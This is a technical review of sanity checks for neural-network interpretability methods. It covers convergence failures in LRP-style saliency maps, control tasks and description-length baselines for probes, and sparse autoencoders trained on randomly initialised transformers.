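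A = [[2, 1], [1, 1]]

A² = [[5, 3], [3, 2]]

A³ = [[13, 8], [8, 5]]

The columns of A are about 18 degrees apart, those of A² less than 3 degrees, and those of A³ 0.4 degrees. Suppose that A³ describes a three-layer network with two input pixels, and that its columns belong to the classes "cat" and "dog". The pixels score 13 and 8 for cat, and 8 and 5 for dog. Software normally rescales a map before displaying it. As shares of the total, the scores become 61.9% and 38.1% for cat, and 61.5% and 38.5% for dog, so nobody could tell the two maps apart by eye.

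The columns converge because each new column is a sum of the old ones with non-negative weights, so it lies between them. Negative entries can prevent this but don't always. If the upper right entry of A is −1, the cube is [[3, −6], [6, −3]], and its columns are about 143 degrees apart. If both off-diagonal entries are −1, the cube is [[13, −8], [−8, 5]], and its columns lie almost on one line, pointing in opposite directions.

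The theorem requires the sequence of matrices to approach a limit that has no column of zeros and no two columns at right angles. It also applies to infinitely long products, while a real network has perhaps 16 or 50 layers. Convolution slows the convergence, since information from distant parts of an image mixes only after many layers. Measurements are therefore needed to show how close the product comes to converging in a real network.

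### Which methods converged

Sixt and colleagues call their measure cosine similarity convergence. They start with two random vectors at a late layer, propagate both backwards using the attribution method's own rule, and compute the cosine similarity between the results at each layer. A value of 1 means the two results point in the same direction, so differences between the starting vectors can change only the scale of the map. They used 200 images with five random vectors each, on VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small six-layer network.

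| Method | What it sends backwards | Converged? |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-α1β0, Deep Taylor, Excitation backpropagation | Positive shares only | Yes |
| LRP-α2β1 | Twice the positive shares minus the negative ones | Yes |
| LRP-α5β4 | Five times the positive shares minus four times the negative ones | Less strongly on VGG-16, with noisier maps |
| PatternAttribution | Relevance times the weights and an estimate of the signal in the data | Yes, but more slowly |
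| DeconvNet, guided backpropagation, RectGrad | Gradients with negative or low values removed | Yes |
| LRP-z | All shares, positive and negative | No |
| DeepLIFT | Positive and negative relevance, which mix | No |

The methods that converged reached a similarity of at least 0.99, with the partial exception of LRP-α5β4. Even on the six-layer network, the median for LRP-α1β0 was above 0.999999. Sixt and colleagues also kept the networks fully trained and computed the map for a different, randomly chosen class. The SSIM between the old and new maps was very close to 1 for the converging methods and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others.

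The proof covers only the rule for positive shares. For PatternAttribution, Sixt and colleagues rely on measurements of one set of trained weights, and for guided backpropagation they cite the analysis by Nie and colleagues.

DeepLIFT compares the network's activations on an image with its activations on a reference input, such as a black or blurred picture. It keeps positive and negative relevance in separate accounts, r⁺ and r⁻. Leaving out a mask that selects certain units, its rule for the positive account in a linear layer is

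r⁺(lower) = W⁺ᵀ·r⁺(upper) + W⁻ᵀ·r⁻(upper)

where W⁺ and W⁻ hold the positive and negative weights. A negative weight turns negative relevance into positive relevance, so each account keeps feeding into the other. When Sixt and colleagues removed this mixing and changed nothing else, DeepLIFT converged like the rest. This is the best evidence in the paper for their explanation, because it switches the problem on in a method that otherwise didn't have it.

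### Earlier signs and attempted repairs

*Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018) had already reported that LRP maps on AlexNet, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet showed the same foreground objects whichever class they were supposed to explain. Its remedy, contrastive LRP, subtracts a map for all the other classes from the map for the chosen one. In the example above, subtracting the dog map from the cat map leaves less than half a percentage point at each pixel, which rescaling then magnifies. The result looks more specific to the class, but Sixt and colleagues point out that the backward pass still converges.

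Another remedy is a composite rule, which uses LRP-z in the fully connected layers and the αβ rule in the convolutional ones. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022), a geoscience study of these methods, describes it as a suggested best practice. On VGG-16, Sixt and colleagues found that randomisation changed the composite maps, but mostly by making whole regions stronger or weaker, while the detail inside each region stayed the same. The composite rule did not solve the problem on ResNet-50, whose last convolutional layers have only 7 × 7 locations, so a few 3 × 3 filters are enough to mix them all.

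*Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017), a review by LRP researchers, reports that LRP-α2β1 worked well on CaffeNet and that LRP-α1β0 was more stable on the deeper GoogLeNet. A longer product of non-negative matrices converges further, so it would produce this kind of stability whether or not the maps were right.

Some users may not need maps that distinguish between classes. Sixt and colleagues give the example of finding signs of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, where local low-level features are predictive and the image contains little conflicting evidence. Maps that don't distinguish between classes become a problem when a photograph contains both a cat and a dog and the user wants to know which one the network relied on.

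### When the input is a factor in the map

Gradient × input has no convergence problem, but every map it produces is the gradient multiplied by the image. In a linear model f(x) = w·x, gradient × input gives the scores w_i·x_i, which add up to the model's output. Integrated gradients gives w_i·(x_i − b_i), where b is the baseline, and these scores add up to f(x) − f(b).

*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) defends the multiplication on this ground. It distinguishes local attribution, which describes how the output responds to a tiny change in a feature, from global attribution, which describes the feature's effect on the output relative to a baseline. Suppose a linear credit model subtracts ten points for every missed payment. The local attribution is −10 for every applicant. The global attribution is 0 for an applicant who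 has never missed a payment, which correctly describes how that applicant got their score.

The defence is sound for linear models, so traces of the input in a map are not automatically a fault. But these traces appear whatever the weights are. Adebayo and colleagues show that, for a linear model with random weights, the plain gradient produces white noise while integrated gradients produces a noisy version of the image. Some methods that look unrelated, such as DeepLIFT, can also show the input in their maps. In ReLU networks without bias terms, and with a baseline of zero, one version of DeepLIFT gives the same result as gradient × input. DeepLIFT can therefore avoid rank-one convergence and still put the image into the map.

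Dividing the map by the image, wherever the image isn't zero, undoes this kind of leakage. It recovers the gradient, which is different in a random network. Division doesn't work for guided backpropagation, because the backward pass itself has reconstructed the image. LRP-α1β0 has both problems. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* formulates it as filtering out negative weights during the backward pass and then multiplying the result by the input.

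The choice of baseline matters even when the arithmetic is right. The blank centre of a handwritten 0 helps distinguish it from an 8, and a classifier may well rely on it, but with a black baseline those pixels receive no attribution.

The usual way of drawing the maps also hides the size of the attributions. Sundararajan and Taly found that the raw attributions from integrated gradients on MNIST summed to almost zero once the network was random, because the network's score for the original label had collapsed. The standard picture hides this difference by scaling every map to the same range of brightness. Printing the sum next to the picture would have shown which network was random.

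### The reply from LRP's developers

Several of the researchers who developed LRP helped write the reply, *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. Its main point, that a half-random network still contains trained layers, applies to LRP as well. The team randomised VGG-16 above its twelfth layer and compared LRP maps from before and after. Both showed facial features, a hat and the outline of a fish. A map computed only from the twelfth layer's activations, without using any class, had much of the same structure.

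Their argument is a better reply to the randomisation test than to Sixt and colleagues' other experiment, in which the network stays fully trained and only the class changes. Maps for two classes should match on features the network can't detect at all. But if they match almost perfectly everywhere, either the network uses the same evidence in the same way for a cat and a spaniel, or the method fails to show the difference.

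A better defence is that LRP is a family of rules, and its developers no longer rely on the one that fails most clearly. For the VGG-16 maps, they used LRP-γ in the convolutional layers, which gives positive contributions extra weight γ, and reduced γ from 1 to 0.01 across the layers. In the fully connected layers, they used a rule that keeps both signs. The proof about non-negative matrices does not cover this combination. But LRP-α2β1 also has negative terms and still converged, so only measurement can show whether this combination converges too.

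*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors* offers a different explanation for both families of methods. It proves that guided backpropagation, RectGrad, LRP-α1β0 and Deep Taylor decomposition all delete terms in a way that pulls the result towards the input. Its version of Nie and colleagues' theorem requires only that filters be equally likely to point in any direction, not that their weights be normally distributed. An experiment on VGG-16 supports this. Weights drawn from a ring, which favour no direction, recovered the image about as well as normal weights, while weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1 did much worse.

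The paper also disputes the rank-one explanation. Setting most upper-layer weights to zero, so that only 0.25% of the inputs to a linear layer remained, removed much of the maps' content, but random weights had no such effect. The paper infers that the maps can respond to some kinds of change in the upper layers. This result is still compatible with Sixt and colleagues' account. Convolutional layers converge mainly within each location, so cutting off nearly all the inputs to a linear layer can still blank out whole regions of a map.

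If these maps show which parts of the input get through the network, they may be useful as filtered images. To test this, the same paper fed maps from guided backpropagation back into a ResNet-18 trained on small photographs. When the network made the same decision from the map alone, that decision was more likely to be correct. Using an edge detector's output as an input-only baseline would show how much of this result depends on the network's own filtering.

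### Relevance propagation in transformers

Transformers contain operations that the original LRP rules did not cover, such as attention and normalisation. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early versions of LRP for transformers applied its rules only inside the attention blocks and left out the redistribution through the MLPs. A widely used successor, AttnLRP, has rules for these operations too. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) writes an efficient form of it as

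R(x) = x ⊙ ∇̃f(x)

Here ⊙ multiplies matching entries, and ∇̃ is a gradient with modified rules for certain layers. This gradient can have negative entries, so the theorem about non-negative matrices doesn't apply, but the input is still a factor in the product. In a language model, that factor is a token's vector rather than a pixel's brightness, so users have no picture where they could recognise it.

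LRP software has improved quickly. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) defines LRP for basic tensor operations instead of whole layers, and covers 31,464 of the 31,465 operations in 15 models, including Llama 3.2 and Mamba. Researchers have also begun to use relevance scores while a model is running. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) uses AttnLRP's rules to reduce false statements by models that process both images and text.

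There is less agreement on whether the scores are right. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) says explanations of transformers lack positional attribution, which is credit for a token's position. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) compares LRP with the effect of removing one input at a time. In LRP's favor, *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) finds it the most faithful of the methods tested on three models of gene activity in cells, two of them built on the language models Gemma 2 and Pythia. The paper tested faithfulness by ranking genes by relevance, masking them, and measuring the effect on the models.

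That is good evidence that the highly ranked genes matter to those models. It doesn't show how much of the ranking comes from what the models learned, since strongly active genes might rank high under any weights. Ranking genes by activity alone, without a network, would be a simple way to find out.

Randomisation tests need a small adjustment for rules that converge, because random upper layers can still reverse the sign of the maps they produce, and a signed correlation would count the reversal as a large change. Sixt and colleagues also compared each map with its negative. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) reinitialises ten randomly chosen layers and scores the change as one minus the absolute correlation, so a map that only flips its sign scores zero for dependence on the weights.

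## Probes, random labels and untrained networks

A saliency method follows a fixed formula, but a probe learns from labelled examples, so its accuracy may come from the network, the words in the input or the probe's own training. These sources are hard to separate in part-of-speech tagging, a common test case. Most English words almost always have the same part of speech, so activations that only preserve which word is in the input are nearly enough to predict the tag, and the probe can have close to a million labels to learn from.

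### Untrained encoders

Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single $&!#\*, vector*, trained probes to predict ten properties of a sentence from a single vector computed by an encoder, a network that turns text into vectors. One encoder was a bidirectional LSTM, which reads a sentence word by word in both directions and updates a list of numbers as it goes. They tested it with random weights and again after training it to translate English into French. The table gives the probes' accuracy in percent on five of the ten properties.

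| Task | Most common answer | Average of word vectors | Untrained encoder | Trained encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense of the main verb | 50.0 | 89.1 | 89.2 | 89.5 |
| Singular or plural subject | 50.0 | 82.1 | 85.8 | 90.3 |
| Depth of the grammatical tree | 17.9 | 37.1 | 46.2 | 51.7 |
| Which of 1,000 words is present | 0.5 | 91.6 | 88.8 | 58.3 |
| Whether a word has been swapped for another | 50.0 | 54.2 | 73.3 | 73.2 |

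Training the encoder improved the tense result by only 0.3 points. The words themselves explain most of the score. In 95.2% of the test sentences, the main verb's tense was also the most common tense in the sentence, so a probe could rely on the other verbs. The "untrained" encoder applied random weights to fastText word vectors, which had already been trained on text, so this baseline still includes the information in those vectors.

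The swapped-word result is harder to explain. Averaging the word vectors barely beat guessing, yet the random encoder did as well as the trained one. Conneau and colleagues suspect that the architecture has useful biases. The dataset may also be partly responsible. A classifier that used only word frequencies scored 38.0%, well below the 50% expected from guessing, which suggests that some pattern in the words reverses between the training and test sentences.

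In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) made the word vectors random as well. Their probe, an MLP with 1,000 hidden units, tagged each word in newspaper text with one of 45 parts of speech. They then repeated the experiment with less training data for the probe.

| Probe's training data | Each word's most frequent tag | Untrained LSTM, first layer | Trained language model, best layer |
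|---|---|---|---|
| All | 89.9 | 93.7 | 96.9 |
| 10% | 88.6 | 90.5 | 96.1 |
| 1% | 81.8 | 74.5 | 94.8 |

A random vector contains no information about grammar, but it can identify a word if every word has a different vector. The random LSTM combines each word's vector with those of neighbouring words. Zhang and Bowman suggested that a probe with enough examples can memorise which combinations of words go with which tags. To check whether the activations held information about neighbouring words, they trained probes to predict a nearby word from an activation. These probes did better on the untrained LSTM than on any trained network.

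The trained networks were therefore better at tagging even though they preserved neighbouring words less well. This is good evidence that training adds grammatical information in a form a probe can use. How much it adds is much less clear, because the gap between trained and untrained networks was 3 points with all the data and 20 points with 1% of it.

### A random label for every word

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can memorise. Their control task gives each distinct word v a random label C(v), drawn from the same 45 tags and with the same overall frequencies as the real ones. Every occurrence of the word gets that label. If the draw makes "run" an adjective, it is an adjective in both "a long run" and "they run". For a sentence x_1, …, x_T, the correct answer is

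C(x_1), C(x_2), …, C(x_T)

Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this one.

The random labels have no connection to grammar, so a probe can predict them only by identifying each word and memorizing its label. It can do no better than chance on words missing from its training data.

Hewitt and Liang tested several probes on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018 made of LSTMs.

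| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, two hidden layers of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| MLP, one hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large MLPs were only 0.1 points better than the linear probe on the real task, but more than 21 points better at learning arbitrary labels. Even the linear probe memorised a great deal. The most popular way to restrain a probe was dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, but it did not reliably help. Smaller hidden layers, less training data and a penalty on large weights did help, though only at some settings.

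Hewitt and Liang also built a control for a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically. The control randomly assigns each distinct word a rule to point to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. An MLP scored 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control, so its selectivity was negative.

Low selectivity means that a probe could have memorised the real task, but doesn't prove that the probe did so. Hewitt and Liang looked for signs of memorisation in the probes' mistakes. The MLP probe often tagged words such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as plural proper nouns, and the linear probe did so less often. They suspect that the MLP combined two separate clues, the plural ending and the proper name, into a category that the network had not formed.

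### Selectivity and the ranking of layers

Earlier studies had found that ELMo's first layer was better than its second for part-of-speech tagging. With a linear probe, however, the second layer had higher selectivity. The control accuracies below are calculated from the other two columns.

| Source of the activations | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained LSTM on ELMo's word vectors | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
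| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

Probes on the second layer were hardly more accurate than probes on the untrained LSTM, and MLP probes were slightly less accurate. Hewitt and Liang attribute this to probes on the first layer and the untrained LSTM relying more on word identity, which is easier to read there. A probe on the second layer can rely less on word identity, so its accuracy must come from something the network has learned.

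The explanation is plausible, but the reversal comes entirely from the control task. The second layer scored 0.6 points lower than the first on the real task and 6 points lower on the control. A layer can gain selectivity just by retaining less information about word identity, without representing grammar any better. Selectivity is easier to interpret when comparing two probes on the same layer.

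Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, returned to the ELMo comparison with a more direct method. They gave the probe the word vector B in every case and measured how much a layer's activation φ(x) added to it:

Perf([B; φ(x)]) − Perf([B; 0])

Perf is the probe's performance, and the zeros replace the activation. For fine-grained English tags, the first layer added 0.21 bits and the second 0.20. The older method, which subtracts the score of a separate probe on B, had given 0.20 and 0.16. Easier access to word identity thus explained most of the first layer's lead, as Hewitt and Liang had suspected, but the second layer still did not surpass the first.

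A model can be learning a property even when selectivity for it is negative. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) tracks selectivity while two language models train. For the length and depth of grammatical dependencies, selectivity was negative at every checkpoint, because word identity is easier to read from the activations than these properties are. But selectivity rose steadily during training, so the models were learning something about both properties.

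### The objection from information theory

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) object to the control labels. In real English "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same label. A lookup table that stores each word's label, and guesses the most common label for new words, therefore solves the task as well as any method can. Pimentel and colleagues also ask why a good probe should be bad at memorising, since knowing a language involves memorising words. The control is meant to measure memorisation, so the lookup table's success is less of a problem. The lack of ambiguity matters more, because a real tagging task also tests whether the probe can use context.

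Their main argument would make the dispute over simple and complex probes unnecessary. Let S be a sentence, T a property such as a word's part of speech, and R the activations that BERT computes from S. The mutual information I(T; R) measures how much knowing R reduces uncertainty about T. Processing data can't add information, so

I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S)

Suppose S is a sentence, R is BERT's activations for it, and T is a grammatical property. Processing can't add information about T, so I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S). If no two sentences produce the same activations, we can in principle recover S from R, so I(T; S) ≤ I(T; R) as well. The two quantities are therefore equal, and BERT's activations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that we would learn about language from a perfect probe, but nothing about BERT. On this view, there is no difference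 between a network encoding a property and a probe learning to predict it, so researchers should always choose the most accurate probe.

The proof also applies to untrained networks. Random weights almost never give two different sentences identical activations, so an untrained network's activations keep all the information in the sentence. Mutual information therefore can't measure what training has added.

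Pimentel and colleagues' own measurements show how far real probes are from perfect ones. They compared a multilingual BERT with fastText vectors, which ignore context, in eleven languages. For each estimate, they chose the best of 50 MLP probes. BERT gave more information about parts of speech in only five languages. It gave more about dependency labels, such as "subject" and "object", in all eleven, but never by more than about 12%. The estimated gain for Turkish parts of speech was −0.13 bits, although in theory it cannot be negative. Pimentel and colleagues attribute such results to limited training data and call for a rigorous definition of how easy information is to extract.

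Hewitt and colleagues build their reply on this point. An encrypted document has the same mutual information with its topic as the decrypted version, but only the decrypted one is any use to a reader without the key. They therefore measure information that a chosen family of functions V can use. Uncertainty about a property Y, given activations R, becomes

H_V(Y | R) = the lowest average of −log f[R](Y) that any f in V achieves

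where f[R](Y) is the probability that f gives to the correct label. Usable information is the reduction in this uncertainty that comes from knowing R. If V contains only linear functions, a network can increase usable information by rearranging what it received, and training can make a difference again.

This answers the theorem, but "the network encodes tense" now means "a function from V can extract tense", so the claim depends on the choice of V. *Pareto Probing* (2020) argues for considering both accuracy and complexity, because researchers can game either one alone. Alignment maps in causal methods raise the same problem.

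### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how much effort a probe needs to reach its accuracy. They imagine that Alice knows the activations and the labels, while Bob knows only the activations, and ask how many bits Alice must send for Bob to learn the labels. If both have the same probe, and it assigns probability p to the correct label, sending that label takes −log2 p bits, which is 1 bit when p is 1/2 and 3 bits when p is 1/8. Without a probe, sending one of 45 tags takes about 5.5 bits.

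Bob has no probe at the start, so the method has to count the cost of giving him one. In the online code, Alice sends the first 0.1% of the labels without a probe. Both then train identical probes on those labels and use them to encode the next block, after which they retrain on everything sent so far. With K possible labels and t_1 examples in the first block, the total length is

L = t_1·log2 K − Σ_i log2 p_i(block i + 1)

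where p_i is the probe trained on the first i blocks. A probe that needs many examples produces a long code even if it is accurate in the end. The alternative, called the variational code, counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights and adds the cost of the labels.

Description length separated real labels from random ones where accuracy did not. On ELMo's word vectors, an MLP probe scored 93.7% on the real tags and 96.3% on the control task, which uses random labels. The description length, measured with the online code, was 173,000 bits for the real tags and 302,000 for the control task. Accuracy was higher on the control task for eight of the ten probe designs tested, but description length was not shorter on it for any of them.

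Voita and Titov also compared ELMo with a version that had random weights above the word vectors. Probes for parts of speech were 97.8% accurate on the trained network and 95.7% on the random one, while the online code was 192,000 bits long for the trained network and 294,000 for the random one. The difference in code length is much larger than the difference in accuracy, but the random layer still made the code considerably shorter than the word vectors alone did. The last two columns below, calculated from their results, give the random layer's reduction in code length as a share of the trained layer's.

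| Task | Word vectors (thousand bits, online) | Random first layer | Trained first layer | Share, online code | Share, variational code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 462 | 294 | 192 | 62% | 77% |
| Dependency labels | 175 | 106 | 74 | 68% | 71% |
| Types of phrase | 1,149 | 1,081 | 570 | 12% | 53% |
| Semantic roles | 381 | 365 | 212 | 9% | 57% |

Voita and Titov stress that their two codes agree, and both rank the trained layer above the random one on all four tasks. But the codes give very different sizes for the difference on phrases and semantic roles. One likely reason is that the online code penalises a probe for needing many examples, which is also the main weakness Zhang and Bowman found in untrained networks. Description length is therefore good evidence that training made a difference, but the size of that difference depends on how a researcher defines a probe's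 effort.

### Control tasks on a random network

Hewitt and Liang assumed that only the probe can learn a control task, since the random labels aren't in the network. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tested this by running the same control task on GPT-2, a transformer language model, and on a copy with random weights. They used ordinary probes and also a prompting method, which keeps GPT-2's weights fixed and trains a prefix of 200 vectors to steer the model towards the right label without a probe.

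| Method | Real task, trained GPT-2 | Control task, trained GPT-2 | Real task, random GPT-2 | Control task, random GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.3 | 74.5 | 13.1 | 7.7 |
| MLP probe | 94.0 | 69.6 | 47.9 | 45.7 |
| Linear probe | 89.6 | 48.8 | 38.8 | 35.8 |

The two control columns show that all three methods did much worse on the random network than on the trained one, so control accuracy doesn't depend on the probe alone. A trained GPT-2 apparently makes words easier to identify, which means selectivity subtracts some of the network's contribution along with the probe's.

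Training doesn't always raise control accuracy. In Hewitt and Liang's experiment, the untrained LSTM had higher control accuracy than either trained layer of ELMo, although it had the advantage of trained word vectors. A correction that works for one architecture may therefore be wrong for another.

Li and colleagues favour prompting because it scores about as low on the random network as always guessing the most common tag, which gets 12.6%. They infer that prompting learns little by itself. The control results make this doubtful, because prompting learned more of the arbitrary labels than the MLP did when the network was trained. Prompting relies on the network to do the computation, so it has little to work with when the weights are random. A low score on a random network therefore doesn't rule out that a method learns the task with help from a trained one.

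### Properties that the network does not need

Even a perfect control would not show whether the network uses what a probe finds. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They trained one set of networks only on pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe still recovered tense from one such LSTM with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for an LSTM trained on the same number of ordinary pairs.

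Much of that information came from pretrained word vectors. When Ravichander and colleagues trained a similar LSTM on the full dataset but started from random word vectors, the probe's accuracy fell from 82.5% to 61.4%, where guessing would give 50%. In separate experiments with artificial data, probes detected properties well above chance even when those properties were random noise with respect to the task. A high probe score is weak evidence that the network uses the property.

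### Baselines in recent work on language models

On some tasks, probes score well even on untrained networks. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) probes language models, including the Pythia series, at many points during pretraining. On three groups of number-comparison tasks, probes scored 0.86 to 0.89 before pretraining began. The same numbers appeared in the probe's training and test data, so a probe could learn a value for each number from its token and reuse it in testing. The paper therefore does not treat these results as evidence that the model encodes the comparison. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports a similar problem with sentiment in film reviews, where its significance test could not distinguish any layer of a pretrained BERT from random versions.

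The clearest recent example is *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025), which probes a network that designs molecules rather than a language model. The probe for drug-likeness scored 0.586 on the trained network and 0.581 on an untrained one, and the difference was small for every other property too. Only the trained network can design good molecules that chemists could make, so it clearly learned something in training that the probes did not detect.

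Results can also differ within one study. In *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, Aduah and Meyer (2025) tested seven language models on six languages. For named entities, such as people and places, every layer did better than the same architecture with random weights. For news topics in Luganda, some layers did worse than an untrained LSTM. Selectivity for parts of speech was positive at every layer in all languages except Igbo.

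Studies of large language models often use a text-only baseline instead. This is usually a simple classifier trained on TF-IDF features, which represent a text by its words and give more weight to those that are rare elsewhere. In *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), a probe identified which of ten emotions a text described with 63.6% accuracy. The TF-IDF baseline reached 54.6%, and a probe on the model's input vectors reached 54.5%. A classifier using only the words therefore achieved most of the probe's gain over the 10% expected from guessing.

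A TF-IDF baseline can be almost as good as an activation probe on questions that matter for safety. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) looks for answers that flatter or agree with the user and measures success by AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. TF-IDF on the text of Gemma-3-12B's answers reached 0.97 for factual questions and 0.91 for opinions, only 0.01 to 0.03 below the activation probe. The gap for Llama-3.1-8B was 0.03 to 0.08. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), TF-IDF reached 0.90 to 0.98 on toxic text and jailbreaks, which are attempts to get round a model's safety training. It did worse on sentiment, where "not bad" is positive, reaching 0.83 compared with 0.97 for a method based on activations.

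Probes still clearly outperform text baselines in some harder tests. *Structured but Silent* (2026) uses 220 queries whose wording suggests the wrong kind of capability. Probes on Llama 3.1 8B identified the capability each query needed with 79.1% accuracy, compared with about 62% for two stronger text baselines. One baseline used sentence vectors from E5, a separate trained model, so the comparison did not depend on word counts alone. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) also found that TF-IDF did significantly worse than its probe when both were trained on synthetic conversations and tested on other datasets.

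These leads are good evidence that the activations make something easier to read than word counts do. They don't show that the text lacks the information, because by Pimentel and colleagues' theorem, nothing computed from the text alone can add information to it. The size of the lead also depends on what the baseline includes. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) predicts whether a model will answer a question correctly. Hidden states added 0.153 to the AUC of a baseline that used only the model's output probabilities, but about 0.05 when the baseline also included six features of the question. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) accounts for this by subtracting the score of the strongest of several baselines from the probe's best score.

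Reasoning models complicate the choice of text for a baseline. *Why2Speak* (2026) finds that probes beat TF-IDF only modestly before a model reasons and by a wide margin afterwards, and infers that the reasoning adds information about the decision. But the TF-IDF baseline used only the prompt, and a fair baseline for the later probes would also include the reasoning the model had written out by then.

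Some recent studies use random labels in a way that cannot detect memorisation. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) uses an attention probe, which can combine activations from many positions, to predict the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1's final answers to multiple-choice questions. The probe scored 88.0% with real labels and 28.2% with random ones, and the paper takes the difference as a sign that the probe isn't learning the task on its own. But if each question gets a new random label, memorising the labels can't help a probe of any capacity with unseen questions. *Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers* (2026) acknowledges this limitation in its own random-label control, which stays at chance by construction. Hewitt and Liang's control can detect memorisation because each word keeps the same random label wherever it appears.

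That design also fails if no word appears in both the training and test data. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which probes language models for the number of times a letter occurs in a word, uses different words for training and testing, and argues that control tasks therefore don't apply. Separating the words stops a probe from looking up memorised answers. But Conneau and colleagues also used different target verbs in their training and test sentences, and their untrained encoder still came within 0.3 points of the trained one when probed for tense.

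## Sparse autoencoders trained on random transformers

A sparse autoencoder has no labels to memorise, so a control task with random labels can't test it. The obvious null model is instead a transformer with random weights. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2026), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained autoencoders on both trained and random transformers and scored the latents with the usual automated metrics. The latents from random transformers often scored about as well as those from trained ones.

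### Five versions of each model

The experiment used Pythia, a family of language models whose developers published the weights from before and after training. Heap and colleagues compared five versions of each model they tested, at sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. An embedding is the vector that a model looks up for each token before the first layer.

| Version | Weights | Embeddings |
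|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Re-randomised, excluding embeddings | Random, with the mean and variance of each trained matrix | Trained |
| Re-randomised, including embeddings | Random, with the mean and variance of each trained matrix | Random, but the same for every occurrence of a token |
| Step 0 | The original random weights | The original random embeddings |
| Control | Trained | A new random vector at every occurrence of a token |

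The control keeps the trained weights but gives a token an unrelated vector each time it appears, so "house" has one vector in one sentence and another in the next. Heap and colleagues therefore expected the latents of a sparse autoencoder trained on this control to score no better than chance.

Each version and layer studied had its own autoencoder, trained on 100 million tokens of text. In the largest models, only some layers were included, such as every fourth layer in Pythia-6.9B. Each autoencoder had 64 times as many latents as the activation had dimensions, or 262,144 for Pythia-6.9B. For each token, it kept the 32 most active latents and set the rest to zero.

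Heap and colleagues drew 100 latents at random from each autoencoder. They gave another language model, Llama 3.1 70B, passages where a latent was active and had it write a description of the latent. They then gave it passages with some tokens marked, and it judged from the description whether the latent was active on the marked tokens. This method is called fuzzing. The score is the AUC of these judgements, so random guessing would score 0.5. They also tried detection scoring, where no tokens are marked and the model only judges which passages make the latent active.

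### Which measures told the models apart

| Measure | Trained and random models compared |
|---|---|
| Fuzzing and detection scores | Similar; the control was much lower |
| Accuracy of the reconstructed activations | Broadly similar; the control was often far lower |
| Sum of the latents' activations | Similar after re-randomisation, but different at step 0 |
| Loss recovered | Not meaningful for random models |
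| Token entropy | Lower in random models, and it did not rise with depth |

The similarity held when Heap and colleagues trained some of the autoencoders on ten times as much text, and when they changed the dictionary size. But results varied more from layer to layer in the smaller models, and the published abstract says only that the scores are similar "in many settings".

The step 0 models differed from the trained ones more than the re-randomised models did, especially in the sum of the latents' activations in larger models. Heap and colleagues suspect this is because training changes the overall size of the weights. Of the two kinds of random model, only the re-randomised models keep the trained size. A difference between a trained model and its step 0 version can therefore reflect the size of the weights rather than anything the model has learned about language.

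Auto-interpretability scores also did not distinguish poor autoencoders from standard ones. On Pythia-1B, Heap and colleagues trained some autoencoders with only twice as many latents as the activation has dimensions, and with four latents active per token. These reconstructed the activations much less accurately than the standard autoencoders, but their latents scored about as well.

### Why loss recovered means nothing for a random model

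Loss recovered measures how much of a layer's contribution to predicting text survives when the autoencoder's output replaces the real activation. If L is the model's average prediction error, then

loss recovered = (L_zero − L_SAE) / (L_zero − L_original)

where L_zero is the error after setting the activation to zero. Suppose a trained model has an error of 3, which rises to 10 with zeros and to 3.7 with the autoencoder. The autoencoder recovers 6.3 of the 7 points, or 90%.

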